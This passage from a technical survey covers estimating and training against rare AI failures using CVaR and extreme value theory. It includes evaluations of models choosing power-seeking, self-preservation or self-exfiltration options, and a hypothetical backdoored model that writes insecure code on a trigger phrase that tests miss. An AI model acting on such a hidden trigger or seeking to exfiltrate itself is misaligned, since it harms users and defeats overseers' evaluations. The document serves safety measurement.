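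Troop, Godin and Yu also derive a confidence interval that remains valid when $\xi$ is between 1/2 and 1, where the losses have infinite variance and the standard intervals for the plug-in average fail. With 50,000 losses, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true CVaR nearly 95% of the time for most distributions, but only 73% of the time for the distribution with $\rho=-0.25$.

These simulations had, on average, 10 to 100 losses beyond VaR, so they show that the correction improves an estimate near the edge of the data. They don't cover the much longer extrapolation in the example above, where the test would contain such a loss only about 10% of the time.

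### Fits to language model scores

In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) asked whether the tail index reveals anything about language models that simpler measures miss. The experiment used four open models, 30,000 prompts that tend to draw toxic replies, and a classifier that scores each reply's toxicity from 0 to 1. Zhou set the requirements for a positive result in advance. The fits produced three apparent findings, all of which turned out to be false.

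The first came from a pilot with 2,000 prompts, which left 100 excesses. Adding random noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise $\xi$ from 0.69 to 0.97. With all 30,000 prompts, the two values were 0.907 and 0.916. The pilot's curves had passed a goodness-of-fit test, since a curve can fit 100 points well even when its $\xi$ is wrong.

The second came from the classifier's upper limit. With a threshold at the 95th percentile, the fit for Mistral-Nemo gave $\xi=1.21$, which implies an infinite CVaR even though the score can't exceed 1. At the 99th percentile, the fit gave $\xi=-1.01$. Many toxic replies scored just below 1, and the generalized Pareto distribution can't fit that cluster. Zhou replaced each score $s$ with $\ln[s/(1-s)]$, which has no upper limit, and $\xi$ at the 99th percentile became $-0.18$. The other three models had values between $-0.10$ and 0.

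A developer who fits transformed scores can convert VaR back directly, because the transformation preserves order. For CVaR, the developer has to convert every quantile beyond VaR and then average the results, because the average of the transformed scores doesn't convert to the average of the original ones.

Some bounded scores need no transformation. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) fits similarity scores with a fixed maximum and finds $\xi=-0.39$. The fitted curve correctly drops to zero at the maximum, whereas a curve with $\xi$ forced to zero assigns probability to impossible scores above it.

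Zhou's third false finding depended on the threshold. Two models with similar averages seemed to have different tail indices at the 97th percentile, but no pair of models met the requirements at the 95th, 96th, 98th or 99th. Anyone who tried several thresholds and published the most interesting result would have reported a false difference.

Comparing two models takes far more data than fitting one curve. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $\Delta$ in $\xi$ at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs about

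$$\frac{15.7\,(1+\xi)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

excesses. Telling 0.2 from 0.4 takes about 660 excesses per model, or 13,000 rollouts if 5% of losses exceed the threshold. The 50 excesses in the worked example are nowhere near enough.

Zhou also scored the same replies by how improbable their words were under another model. This score has no upper limit, but the goodness-of-fit test still rejected the generalized Pareto shape for every model at all three thresholds tried. The theorem guarantees a good fit at some threshold, but that threshold may be too high for a realistic test to use.

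### Forecasting the worst prompt in a deployment

Jones and colleagues apply extreme value theory to prompt risks $r(x)$ instead of losses, and forecast the highest risk among $n$ deployment prompts from a much smaller set of $m$ test prompts. This can work even if the test contains no failure, because a prompt with a risk of one in a million still adds a data point to the fit.

They first transform each risk into a score,

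$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln r),$$

which rises with $r$ but has no upper limit, so no forecast can imply a probability above 1. They then assume that high scores have an exponential tail, which is the generalized Pareto distribution with $\xi$ fixed at zero. The logarithm of the share of prompts that score above $\psi$ is then a straight line, $a\psi+b$ with negative $a$. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the point where one prompt in $n$ scores higher:

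$$\psi_n=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a}.$$

The printed formula has the sign of $b$ reversed. Converting back shows that $-\ln r$ for the worst prompt falls as $n^{1/a}$.

Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 test prompts has $r=10^{-6}$, so that $-\ln r$ is 13.8, and the exponent is $-0.1$. Among 100,000 prompts, $-\ln r$ for the riskiest one falls to $13.8 \times 100^{-0.1}=8.7$, a risk of about $1.6\times10^{-4}$. An exponent fitted to ten points is uncertain by at least about a third, and changing it by a third in either direction moves the forecast to $4\times10^{-5}$ or $6\times10^{-4}$.

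Jones and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of behaviour. For misuse, they generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics and measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two models' base versions were to give a harmful answer. For misaligned actions, they wrote 100,000 sets of background instructions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and asked it multiple-choice questions that included an option to seek power, preserve itself or self-exfiltrate (copy its own weights or other important information elsewhere). Most forecasts extrapolated from samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to sets of 10,000 to 90,000.

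The baseline fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the ten highest. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the estimate is off by a factor of ten.

| Behaviour and forecast | Line through top ten | Normal fit to all |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: risk of the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of prompts above a given risk | 0.8 | 3.7 |
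| Misuse: chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choice: risk of the worst prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choice: share of prompts above a given risk | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The normal fit does worse because typical values are a poor guide to extreme ones. *Forecasting extreme outcomes* (AidanGoth, 2023) gives the example of human height. A normal distribution describes height well within two or three standard deviations of the average, but underestimates how tall the tallest people are.

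The fitted line's average error for the worst misuse prompt fell from 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 test prompts to 1.3 with 1,000, while the normal fit hardly improved. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk across 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time.

Some forecasts were much worse than the average errors suggest. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their forecasts of the worst misuse prompt were within a factor of ten. Given the average error, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 100 on average. The errors for misaligned choices were very small partly because of easy cases, where some test prompt already made the misaligned answer likely. When no test prompt raised the misaligned answer's probability above 50%, the error was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the normal fit.

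### Which way the forecasts err

The line underestimated the worst misuse prompt only 34% of the time, so it usually erred on the safe side. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) traces part of this tendency to how the method places points on the graph. The method assumes that a share $i/(m+1)$ of all prompts score above the $i$-th highest test score. That is right on average, but the method uses the logarithm of the share, and the average of a logarithm is lower than the logarithm of the average. On the log scale, the highest scores are therefore rarer than their positions on the graph indicate, and the extended line tends to rise too quickly. A different rule for placing the points removes this bias but not the noise from having only ten points.

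The forecast is too high if the scores have a lighter tail than an exponential distribution, and too low if they have a heavier one. Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts were too high on average for the length of a model's replies and for the toxicity of a set of conversations, apparently because both scores level off near a maximum.

The third source of error is a rare kind of prompt that the test misses. If one prompt in 1,000 belongs to an unusually dangerous kind, a test of 100 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 10,000 will contain about ten. If the test contains none, the line describes only the ordinary prompts, and the forecast can be far too low.

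Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real user prompts that a moderation system had marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. They used eleven open models with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. For every model, the typical forecast from 44 prompts was too low at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was furthest below the truth, the true risk of the worst prompt was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. These errors are about as large as those of Jones and colleagues with 100 prompts, but they are more dangerous because they understate the risk. Larger models were no more predictable than smaller ones.

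### A forecast without a fitted curve

Angell and colleagues also predict the risk of unseen prompts, using the prompt risks they estimated by importance sampling. If a share $F(\tau)$ of prompts have a risk of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent prompts has a higher risk is

$$1-F(\tau)^n.$$

They estimate $F$ directly from the test prompts. They fit no limiting distribution, although they present the forecast as an application of extreme value theory. They used a random 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests as the test and the rest as the deployment. The predictions agreed well with the risks in the deployment group.

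This is much easier than the problem Jones and colleagues address. The deployment was only 2.3 times as large as the test, and rewordings of almost every request fell into both groups, so the unseen prompts contained almost no new requests. The formula also can't forecast a risk higher than any in the test, because that requires a fitted tail. For a test of 2,300 prompts and a deployment of 5,400, it gives a 90% chance of exceeding a level just below the highest test risk and no chance of exceeding a level just above it.

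### Objections to the forecasts

For most of their misuse results, Jones and colleagues used one of two substitutes for the probability of a harmful answer. The first is the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single run of the model to calculate but leaves out every other way to give the same information. The second is the probability of a key word after the model has already begun that sentence. It is usually higher, but it applies only if an attacker can write the beginning of the model's answer. A forecast could be accurate for either measure and still be wrong about how likely a harmful answer is.

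Jones and colleagues partly answered this by sampling whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counting those that contained the key word. Their forecasts, extrapolating from up to 1,000 prompts to as many as 10,000, had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst deployment prompt would be no riskier than the worst test prompt. They drew only 100 to 500 answers per prompt, so the experiment covered relatively common failures. Angell and colleagues suggest using their importance sampling estimates in the same forecast, which would extend it to rarer failures.

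Estimating each prompt's risk by sampling creates a new problem, because the fit uses only the highest estimates. Suppose all 1,000 test prompts have a true risk of 1% and the developer draws 100 answers from each. A few prompts will show five failures by luck. The ten highest estimates will then suggest a tail of risky prompts that doesn't exist. Drawing fresh answers for the prompts with the highest estimates would correct this with little extra computation.

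The fitted line may also reflect how the developer collected the prompts. In the misuse tests, one model wrote all the prompts for a topic from the same instructions, so the forecast describes the worst prompt that model would eventually write. Rewording a request can change its risk by orders of magnitude, so a collection with one wording per request could have a very different tail from one with 25 wordings per request.

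Jones and colleagues recommend taking test prompts from earlier real use or from a small trial release. That makes the collection more realistic, but the tests on real toxic prompts show that the forecast can still be too low. Their results also varied a great deal between random test sets from the same collection. Averaging the forecasts from many such sets halved the error for the share of risky misuse prompts, but a developer with one test set would have to collect more prompts to do this.

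User behaviour also changes after release, and Jones and colleagues did not test the effect of such changes. Schwarzer and Niekum tested it in a game where users try to make a model reveal a password. When the test contained only the mildest kind of attack and the deployment contained others, the squared error of the forecast was 4.5 times as large. Even a tiny change can matter at scale. If one deployment prompt in a million uses a newly discovered attack, the test and deployment prompts are almost identical by most measures, but a billion deployment prompts will contain a thousand uses of the attack.

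Developers can reduce this problem by refitting the line to live traffic, as Jones and colleagues propose. The forecast then starts from more prompts, extends over a shorter range and includes new attacks once people use them, but it still can't account for attacks that nobody has tried.

Most of the experiments also span less than three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues argue that reaching billions of prompts would need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic graph. But a kind of prompt that makes up one in ten million would probably not appear among their 100,000 prompts on a topic, so accurate forecasts at that scale are no evidence that such prompts are harmless.

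### Where there is no tail to fit

The method cannot extrapolate from plain pass/fail results. If every loss is 0 or 1, all the excesses over any threshold between them are equal, and a test without failures has no excesses. Prompt risk avoids this problem by turning many passes and failures into a graded number, but only if sampling finds some failures. A prompt with a risk of one in a million will almost certainly produce no failures in 100 answers, so its estimated risk will be zero and its score minus infinity.

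Judges that give only a few possible scores cause the same difficulty. With Angell and colleagues' five-value judge, only a score of 1 exceeds a threshold of 0.75, so every excess is 0.25. Transforming the scores doesn't help, because they still take only five values. A judge that gives continuous scores up to a fixed maximum is usable if the scores don't pile up near the maximum, or if a transformation spreads them out.

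A mixture of failure types is harder to detect. Suppose 5% of an agent's rollouts exceed the threshold because of minor mistakes, with exponential excesses that average 1, and one rollout in 10,000 deletes a database, with a loss about 50 above the threshold. A test of 1,000 rollouts has a 90% chance of containing no deletions. The fitted tail may then match the minor mistakes very well but put the CVaR of the worst one in 10,000 rollouts at about 7 above the threshold, when the true value is about 50. The theorem still applies to the full distribution, but only at thresholds higher than any loss in the sample.

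The problem is worst when a failure depends on a trigger that the test never includes. Suppose a model writes insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt, and an otherwise identical model doesn't. If no test prompt contains the phrase, both models get the same scores, and any method that extrapolates from those scores will give both the same forecast.

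## Why gradients of tail objectives are biased

A developer may want to reduce a model's CVaR as well as measure it. Training does this by adjusting the model's parameters $\theta$, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps. Each step follows the *gradient*, the slope of the objective with respect to each parameter. The exact gradient depends on every possible outcome, so training estimates it from a batch of samples. This estimate can be unbiased for the average loss, but it is usually biased for CVaR because training must also use the batch to estimate where the tail begins.

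### Changing losses and changing probabilities

Parameters can affect the tail by changing the loss on each sample or by changing how often each sample occurs. The first happens when a developer trains an image classifier on a fixed set of labelled photos. The second happens when a language model learns from its own rollouts, since the loss of a given rollout is fixed. *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (Tamar, Glassner and Mannor, 2015) gives investing as an example of the first kind, because a portfolio usually doesn't affect the prices of its assets. Its examples of the second kind include queueing systems and reinforcement learning.

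For the classifier, the gradient follows from the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula, $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_t\,\{t + E[(L-t)_+]/\alpha\}$. At the minimizing threshold, VaR, a small change in $t$ has no first-order effect, so we can hold $t$ fixed while differentiating:

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = E[\,\nabla L \mid L \ge \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha\,].$$

The gradient of CVaR is the average gradient over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of examples. Examples enter and leave the tail as the parameters change, but the ones that swap places have losses near VaR, so the swaps don't affect the gradient.

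### The gradient when probabilities change

For the second case, Tamar and colleagues start from the definitions. Let $f(\ell)$ be the probability density of the loss, $b$ the largest possible loss and $v$ the VaR. For a continuous loss,

$$\alpha = \int_v^b f(\ell)\,d\ell, \qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_v^b \ell\, f(\ell)\,d\ell.$$

Both $f$ and $v$ depend on $\theta$. With a dot for the derivative with respect to one parameter, differentiating the two equations gives

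$$0 = \int_v^b \dot f\,d\ell - \dot v f(v), \qquad \dot{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\left[\int_v^b \ell\,\dot f\,d\ell - v\,\dot v f(v)\right].$$

The last term in each equation appears because the edge of the tail moves. The first equation says that $\dot v f(v)$ equals $\int_v^b \dot f\,d\ell$. Substituting this into the second leaves

$$\dot{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_v^b (\ell - v)\,\dot f\,d\ell.$$

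Since $\dot f$ is $f$ times the derivative of $\ln f$, we can write the integral as an average over the tail. The density of the loss is usually too complicated to calculate, but Tamar and colleagues prove that the probability $P_\theta(y)$ of the whole rollout $y$ can take its place:

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = E\big[(L - \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha)\,\nabla \ln P_\theta(y) \;\big|\; L \ge \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha\big].$$

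This is a *likelihood-ratio gradient*, which weights the gradient of each rollout's log-probability by a loss. For a language model, $\nabla \ln P_\theta(y)$ is the sum of the gradients of the log-probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. Responses from software tools are excluded from this sum, as they are from importance weights.

### Why VaR has to be subtracted

Ordinary policy-gradient training, which minimizes the average loss, also subtracts a constant called a *baseline* from each loss. Any constant gives the right gradient on average, because probabilities add up to 1, so $\nabla \ln P_\theta(y)$ averages to zero over all rollouts. Developers choose the constant to reduce noise.

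Over the tail alone, $\nabla \ln P_\theta(y)$ doesn't average to zero, so the constant subtracted from the loss affects the gradient. The correct constant is VaR, because the tail always contains a fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. Suppose VaR is 8 and training makes a rollout with a loss of 60 slightly rarer. Rollouts with losses near 8 then enter the tail to replace the lost probability, so CVaR improves in proportion to $60 - 8 = 52$, not 60.

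A developer might instead take the worst rollouts and apply the ordinary policy gradient to them without a baseline. By the first of the two differentiated equations, this adds an error of

$$\frac{v\,\dot v f(v)}{\alpha}$$

to each component of the gradient. More rollouts don't reduce this error, so the estimator is inconsistent. The error is proportional to VaR, which means that it depends on where the loss scale has its zero. Adding 100 to every loss leaves the comparison between any two models unchanged, but it can completely change this gradient.

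Tamar and colleagues show with a simple example that the error can be arbitrarily large. If the loss has a normal distribution with mean $\theta$ and variance 1, and $\alpha$ is 50%, then CVaR is $\theta + \sqrt{2/\pi}$ and its slope is exactly 1. Without the baseline, the estimated slope converges to

$$1 + \sqrt{2/\pi}\;\theta \approx 1 + 0.8\,\theta.$$

(They print this expression for returns, but for returns the plus should be a minus.) At $\theta = 10$ the estimate is nine times too large. Below $\theta \approx -1.25$ it has the wrong sign, so training would make the losses worse. Negative losses are common in reinforcement learning, where the loss is often a positive reward with its sign reversed.

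### The bias from a sample quantile

In practice VaR is unknown, so the estimator of Tamar and colleagues takes it from the batch:

1. Draw $n$ rollouts and sort them by loss.
2. Let $k$ be $\alpha n$, rounded up if necessary, and use the $k$-th largest loss $\hat v$ as the VaR.
3. Add up $(L_i - \hat v)\,\nabla \ln P_\theta(y_i)$ over the rollouts with losses of at least $\hat v$, and divide by $\alpha n$.

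The estimate converges to the true gradient as $n$ grows, but it is biased at any fixed $n$. Tamar and colleagues split the error into two parts. The first comes from rollouts near the threshold that fall on the wrong side of it, and it is small because their weights $L_i - \hat v$ are close to zero. The second, larger part is the error in $\hat v$ multiplied by the average of $\nabla \ln P_\theta(y)$ over the tail. A sample quantile is typically wrong by an amount proportional to $n^{-1/2}$, so the bias is at most of that order.

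This is only an upper bound, because the proof uses the quantile's absolute error and ignores cancellation between overestimates and underestimates. We can calculate the bias exactly when the loss is exponential with mean $\theta$. At $\theta = 1$ and $\alpha$ = 1%, the true slope of CVaR is 5.61. The table shows the average estimate with the $k$-th largest loss as the threshold and with the next largest.

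| Rollouts | $k$ | Threshold at the $k$-th largest | Threshold at the $(k+1)$-th largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 5.19 |
| 200 | 2 | 2.94 | 5.38 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5.09 | 5.56 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 5.55 | 5.60 |

The first row is zero in every batch, not just on average, because with $k = 1$ the threshold is the largest loss in the batch. The only rollout in the tail then has a weight of $L_i - \hat v = 0$, and the model learns nothing. More generally, only $k-1$ rollouts contribute to a sum that the method divides by $k$. In this example, the bias shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, much faster than the bound guarantees.

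A gradient estimate that is 9% too small only shortens each step when there is a single parameter, but with many parameters the bias can differ between them and also change the direction of the step.

Similar biases affect other objectives that depend on a quantile. In *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2025) study penalties based on different measures of variability. One measure is the average distance of outcomes from their median, and using the sample median biases the gradient, with the same $n^{-1/2}$ bound. Another, the Gini deviation, is half the average absolute difference between two independent outcomes. It doesn't depend on a quantile, and they derive an unbiased gradient estimate for it from a single batch.

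### What a batch really optimizes

A biased gradient of one objective can be an unbiased gradient of another. In supervised training, the usual method computes the plug-in CVaR of each batch and follows its gradient, which is the average gradient of the worst $\alpha n$ examples. Levy and colleagues point out that averaging this gradient over all possible batches gives the gradient of

$$\bar C_n(\theta) = E\big[\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha\big],$$

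the average plug-in CVaR of a batch of size $n$. They call this the *surrogate objective*. Training therefore minimizes the surrogate, which is never higher than the true CVaR because the plug-in estimate is too low on average.

The same surrogate applies to policy training if the threshold is the $(k+1)$-th largest loss and $\alpha n$ is a whole number $k$. By the likelihood-ratio rule,

$$\nabla \bar C_n = E\Big[\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha \sum_{i=1}^n \nabla \ln P_\theta(y_i)\Big].$$

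In the term for rollout $i$, we can subtract any quantity that depends only on the other rollouts without changing its average. A good choice is the plug-in CVaR recomputed with $L_i$ set to the lowest possible loss. If rollout $i$ is among the worst $k$, this change brings the $(k+1)$-th largest loss into the tail average, so the subtraction leaves $L_i$ minus that loss, divided by $k$. Otherwise it leaves zero. The result is the estimator of Tamar and colleagues with the threshold moved down by one place.

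This explains the last column of the table. Exponential losses scale with their mean, so at $\theta = 1$ the slope of the surrogate equals its value. The numbers for 100, 1,000 and 10,000 rollouts therefore match the average plug-in CVaRs calculated earlier for the same distribution.

The batch size is therefore part of the objective. In a batch of 100, the plug-in CVaR is the largest loss whether $\alpha$ is 1% or one in a million, so a developer training on such batches minimizes the average largest loss out of 100 in both cases. With batches of one, the surrogate is the average loss.

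### Binary failures

With the binary losses used earlier (1 for a failure, which has probability $p$, and 0 otherwise) and $\alpha$ = 1%, the true CVaR is $\min(100p, 1)$. The surrogate for batches of 100 is the chance that a batch contains a failure, so the surrogate and its slope in $p$ are

$$\bar C_{100} = 1-(1-p)^{100}, \qquad \frac{d\bar C_{100}}{dp} = 100\,(1-p)^{99}.$$

The next table compares this slope with the true one, and with the slope for batches of 1,000.

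| Failure rate $p$ | True slope | Batches of 100 | Batches of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.5% | 100 | 61 | 97 |
| 2% | 0 | 13.5 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

At a failure rate of 0.5%, the surrogate provides only 61% of the training signal it should. This matters when the developer also wants the model to be useful and adds CVaR to the average loss as a penalty, because the penalty is then effectively 39% weaker.

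At $p$ = 2%, the exact objective has no slope, because the worst 1% of rollouts are all failures and remain so if $p$ falls to 1.9%. The surrogate still has a slope because some batches of 100 contain few failures by chance. With the threshold at the second largest loss, a batch contributes to the gradient only if it contains exactly one failure. This happens in 27% of batches, and the estimated slope in each of them is $1/p = 50$, so the average over all batches is 13.5.

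The bias can weaken the gradient signal or create one where the exact objective has none. The second effect is useful at a failure rate of 2%, which a developer would want to reduce. Larger batches nearly remove that signal because they follow the exact objective more closely. At failure rates far below 1%, the bias almost disappears, but failures also become rare in the batches. At $p = 10^{-6}$, only about one in 10,000 batches of 100 samples contains a failure, and the rest contribute nothing to the gradient.

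Some methods minimize an average loss while keeping CVaR below a limit. For these methods, bias in the CVaR estimate matters as well as bias in its gradient. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and a developer checks it using the plug-in CVaR averaged over batches of 100 samples. Training can then settle at a failure rate of 0.69%, where the average estimate is 0.5 but the true CVaR is 0.69.

### Larger batches or a different objective

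Training for longer averages out random errors in the gradient but not its bias. If the steps have sizes $\epsilon_1, \epsilon_2, \dots$ and the gradient estimate at step $i$ has bias $B_i$, the convergence theorem of Tamar and colleagues requires

$$\sum_i \epsilon_i = \infty, \qquad \sum_i \epsilon_i^2 < \infty, \qquad \sum_i \epsilon_i\,|B_i| < \infty.$$

The first condition ensures that training doesn't stall before it reaches an optimum, and the second ensures that the noise dies out. The third limits the total distance that bias can push the parameters. With a fixed batch size, $|B_i|$ generally stays above some positive number, so the third sum is infinite whenever the first is.

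The batches therefore have to grow, but they can grow slowly. Tamar and colleagues suggest steps of size $1/i$ and batches of size $(\ln i)^4$. The bias is then at most proportional to $1/(\ln i)^2$, and the sum of step size times this bound, $1/(i\,(\ln i)^2)$, is finite. These batches contain about 2,300 rollouts at step 1,000 and 36,000 at step one million, although the theorem fixes only their rate of growth, not their initial size. The theorem guarantees only a local optimum, where no small change to the parameters would lower CVaR.

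Prashanth (2014), in *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs*, reaches the same conclusion for training with a limit on CVaR. The paper rules out constant batch sizes because the bias has to vanish, so the batch size grows as a power of the step number. One formula in the batch algorithm needs correcting because it averages the losses in a batch before comparing them with VaR. In a large batch, that average will nearly always be below VaR, which makes the gradient zero. Each rollout's loss has to be compared with VaR separately.

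Growing batches can require many samples. Bhavsar and Prashanth analyse a method that estimates CVaR at two nearby settings of the parameters and divides the difference by the distance between them. Dividing by this small distance magnifies the bias of the CVaR estimates. They prove that $N$ training steps need about $N^2$ samples in total under one set of assumptions and $N^3$ under another, compared with $N$ when gradients are unbiased. Training takes fewer steps under the second set, but under either set it needs about $\epsilon^{-6}$ samples to bring the average squared length of the gradient below $\epsilon$. Halving $\epsilon$ therefore multiplies the number of samples by 64, compared with 4 when gradients are unbiased.

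These worst-case guarantees allow for different errors in the CVaR estimates at the two settings. If both estimates are too low by the same amount, the errors cancel.

The alternative is to keep the batch size fixed and accept the surrogate. If the surrogate is never more than $\delta$ below the true CVaR, the parameters that minimize it have a true CVaR within $\delta$ of the best possible. For convex losses, which have no local minima other than the global one, Levy and colleagues prove that after $T$ steps the remaining error is at most proportional to

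$$\delta + \frac{1}{\sqrt{T}},$$

if we leave out constants that depend on the problem. Longer training reduces only the second term. Their general bound on the bias of the plug-in CVaR guarantees a $\delta$ of a tenth of the maximum loss only with batches of 90,000 at $\alpha$ = 1%.

Much smaller batches were enough in their experiments, which trained the last layer of image classifiers. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photos, they set $\alpha$ to 10%. Training with batches of 10, which uses only the worst example at each step, came within 2% of the lowest CVaR found in any run after 20 passes through the data. Batches of 500 took 9 passes, and exact gradients computed from all the photos took 245.

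When Levy and colleagues measured the bias for the trained classifiers, the surrogate for small batches was far below the true CVaR, as the theory predicts. They suggest that this gap was nearly the same for all parameter settings. A constant gap does not change the gradient, however large the gap is. In the binary example, however, the gap grows from 0.005 at $p$ = 0.1% to 0.37 at $p$ = 1%, so the gradient is badly wrong.

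Tamar and colleagues also used a fixed batch size when they trained a model to play Tetris, with 1,000 games per step and $\alpha$ = 5%. Compared with a model trained by ordinary policy gradient, theirs scored lower on average but higher in its worst games. It avoided building deep gaps, which can earn a large score if the right piece arrives but bring the stack closer to the top of the board. Tetris scores are whole numbers, while the theory assumes a continuous loss. Adding tiny random noise to the scores would satisfy this assumption, but they saw no problems without it.

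In these experiments, the tail contained between 2% and 10% of outcomes, and the losses were graded. At $\alpha$ = 5%, 49 of the 1,000 Tetris games in each batch contributed to the gradient. At $\alpha = 10^{-6}$, getting 49 contributing games would take 50 million rollouts per step.

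## Gradient estimators that remove or control the bias

The plug-in CVaR gradient is biased because training uses the same batch to set the threshold and compute the gradient. A developer can avoid this bias by learning the threshold along with the model, reduce it by occasionally drawing a much larger batch, or replace CVaR with a similar objective that can be estimated from a batch without bias. Every option increases variance, and the increase grows as $\alpha$ shrinks.

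### Learning the threshold

The Rockafellar-Uryasev formula finds CVaR by minimizing over a threshold $t$. A developer can treat $t$ as one more parameter and train it together with the model's parameters $\theta$ to minimize

$$g(\theta,t) = t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,E\big[(L_\theta - t)_+\big].$$

If the developer sets $t$ before drawing a sample, $g$ is a plain average, so even one sample gives an unbiased gradient. The gradient for a classifier that learns from fixed examples is as follows.

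| Loss on the sample | Gradient for the model | Gradient for the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Above $t$ | $\nabla L/\alpha$ | $1 - 1/\alpha$ |
| Below $t$ | 0 | 1 |

When a language model learns from its own rollouts, $(L-t)\,\nabla \ln P_\theta(y)/\alpha$ takes the place of $\nabla L/\alpha$.

This gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of $g$ at the current threshold $t$. Since $g$ is never below CVaR and equals it when $t$ is VaR, minimizing $g$ over both $\theta$ and $t$ gives the lowest possible CVaR.

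The drawback is that updates to the model are rare and large. At $\alpha$ = 1% and with $t$ near VaR, only one sample in 100 changes the model, and its gradient is multiplied by 100. The threshold $t$ moves down slightly after each loss below it and up 99 times as far after each loss above it. At $\alpha = 10^{-6}$, one upward step cancels about a million downward steps. If that step carries $t$ above every loss the model produces, the model gets no updates until $t$ has drifted back down.

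Soma and Yoshida prove that for convex losses between 0 and 1, one pass through $n$ samples brings the expected CVaR to within roughly $1/(\alpha\sqrt n)$ of the best possible, up to constants that depend on the problem. If the loss changes by at most 1 per unit of distance between parameter settings, and no two permitted settings are more than 1 apart, the bound guarantees an error below 0.1 after about four million samples at $\alpha = 1\%$ and $4 \times 10^{14}$ at $\alpha = 10^{-6}$.

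The bound is pessimistic because it allows for a threshold so low that nearly every loss exceeds it. But the method also did poorly at small $\alpha$ in an experiment by Levy and colleagues, who trained a digit classifier at five values of $\alpha$ from 2% down to 0.02% and compared the learned threshold with plug-in gradients from batches of 500. The methods did about equally well at 2%, but the learned threshold, though unbiased, fell further behind as $\alpha$ shrank. The plug-in method did better even at the three smallest values, where $\alpha n$ was 1 or less. There it used only the worst image in each batch, so it followed the same biased objective all three times.

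Soma and Yoshida also smooth the kink at $L = t$, which lets their theory cover repeated passes through the data. Smoothing brings back some bias. If it raises $(L-t)_+$ by up to $\varepsilon$, it raises the objective by up to $\varepsilon/\alpha$ (their paper gives $\varepsilon$, omitting the division by $\alpha$), so $\varepsilon$ has to be much smaller than $\alpha$ to keep this bias small.

With a fixed training set, a developer can avoid the large gradients by storing a sampling probability for each example and raising it when the example's loss is high. In tests by Levy and colleagues, this method converged faster than plug-in batches on digits but much more slowly on ImageNet. They suggest that its speed depends on how many training examples are misclassified, which was below 100 for digits and above 100,000 for ImageNet. The method can't store probabilities for rollouts that a language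 model hasn't generated yet.

### Multilevel Monte Carlo

Large batches reduce the bias of the plug-in gradient, but drawing 10,000 samples at every step is expensive. *Multilevel Monte Carlo* has the same average gradient as a large batch but usually draws a small one. Levy and colleagues adapted a 2015 version by Blanchet and Glynn. Let $n_0$ be a small batch size and $n = 2^m n_0$ the target size. Each training step works like this:

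1. Draw a random level $J$ between 1 and $m$. Level $j$ has probability $q_j = 2^{-j}$, except that the last level has probability $q_m = 2^{-(m-1)}$ so that the total is 1.
2. Draw $2^J n_0$ samples and compute the plug-in gradient on the whole batch and on each half.
3. Subtract the average of the two half-batch gradients from the whole-batch gradient. The difference is the correction $\Delta_J$.
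4. Compute the plug-in gradient on the first $n_0$ samples and add $\Delta_J/q_J$.

Suppose $\alpha = 1\%$, $n_0 = 100$ and $J = 1$. The full batch of 200 gives the average gradient of its two worst samples, and each half gives the gradient of its own worst sample. About half the time, the two worst samples fall in different halves and the correction is zero. Otherwise, both fall in the same half, so the average over the halves includes a milder sample in place of the second-worst, and the correction reverses that substitution.

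Dividing by $q_J$ makes up for how seldom each level comes up, so every level contributes its full correction on average. Each half is an ordinary batch of half the size. If $\bar G_k$ is the average plug-in gradient for batches of size $k$, the average of the whole estimate is

$$\bar G_{n_0} + \sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(\bar G_{2^j n_0} - \bar G_{2^{j-1} n_0}\big) = \bar G_n,$$

because all the intermediate terms cancel. The estimate is therefore unbiased for the surrogate objective of batch size $n$. It keeps whatever bias a batch of $n$ has relative to the true CVaR.

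The expected number of samples is easy to add up. Each level below the last contributes $2^{-j} \times 2^j n_0 = n_0$, and the last contributes $2n_0$, for a total of

$$n_0(m+1) = n_0\left(1 + \log_2 \frac{n}{n_0}\right).$$

With $n_0 = 10$ and $m = 10$, a step uses 110 samples on average but has the same bias as a step that uses a batch of 10,240. Doubling that batch size adds ten samples to the average.

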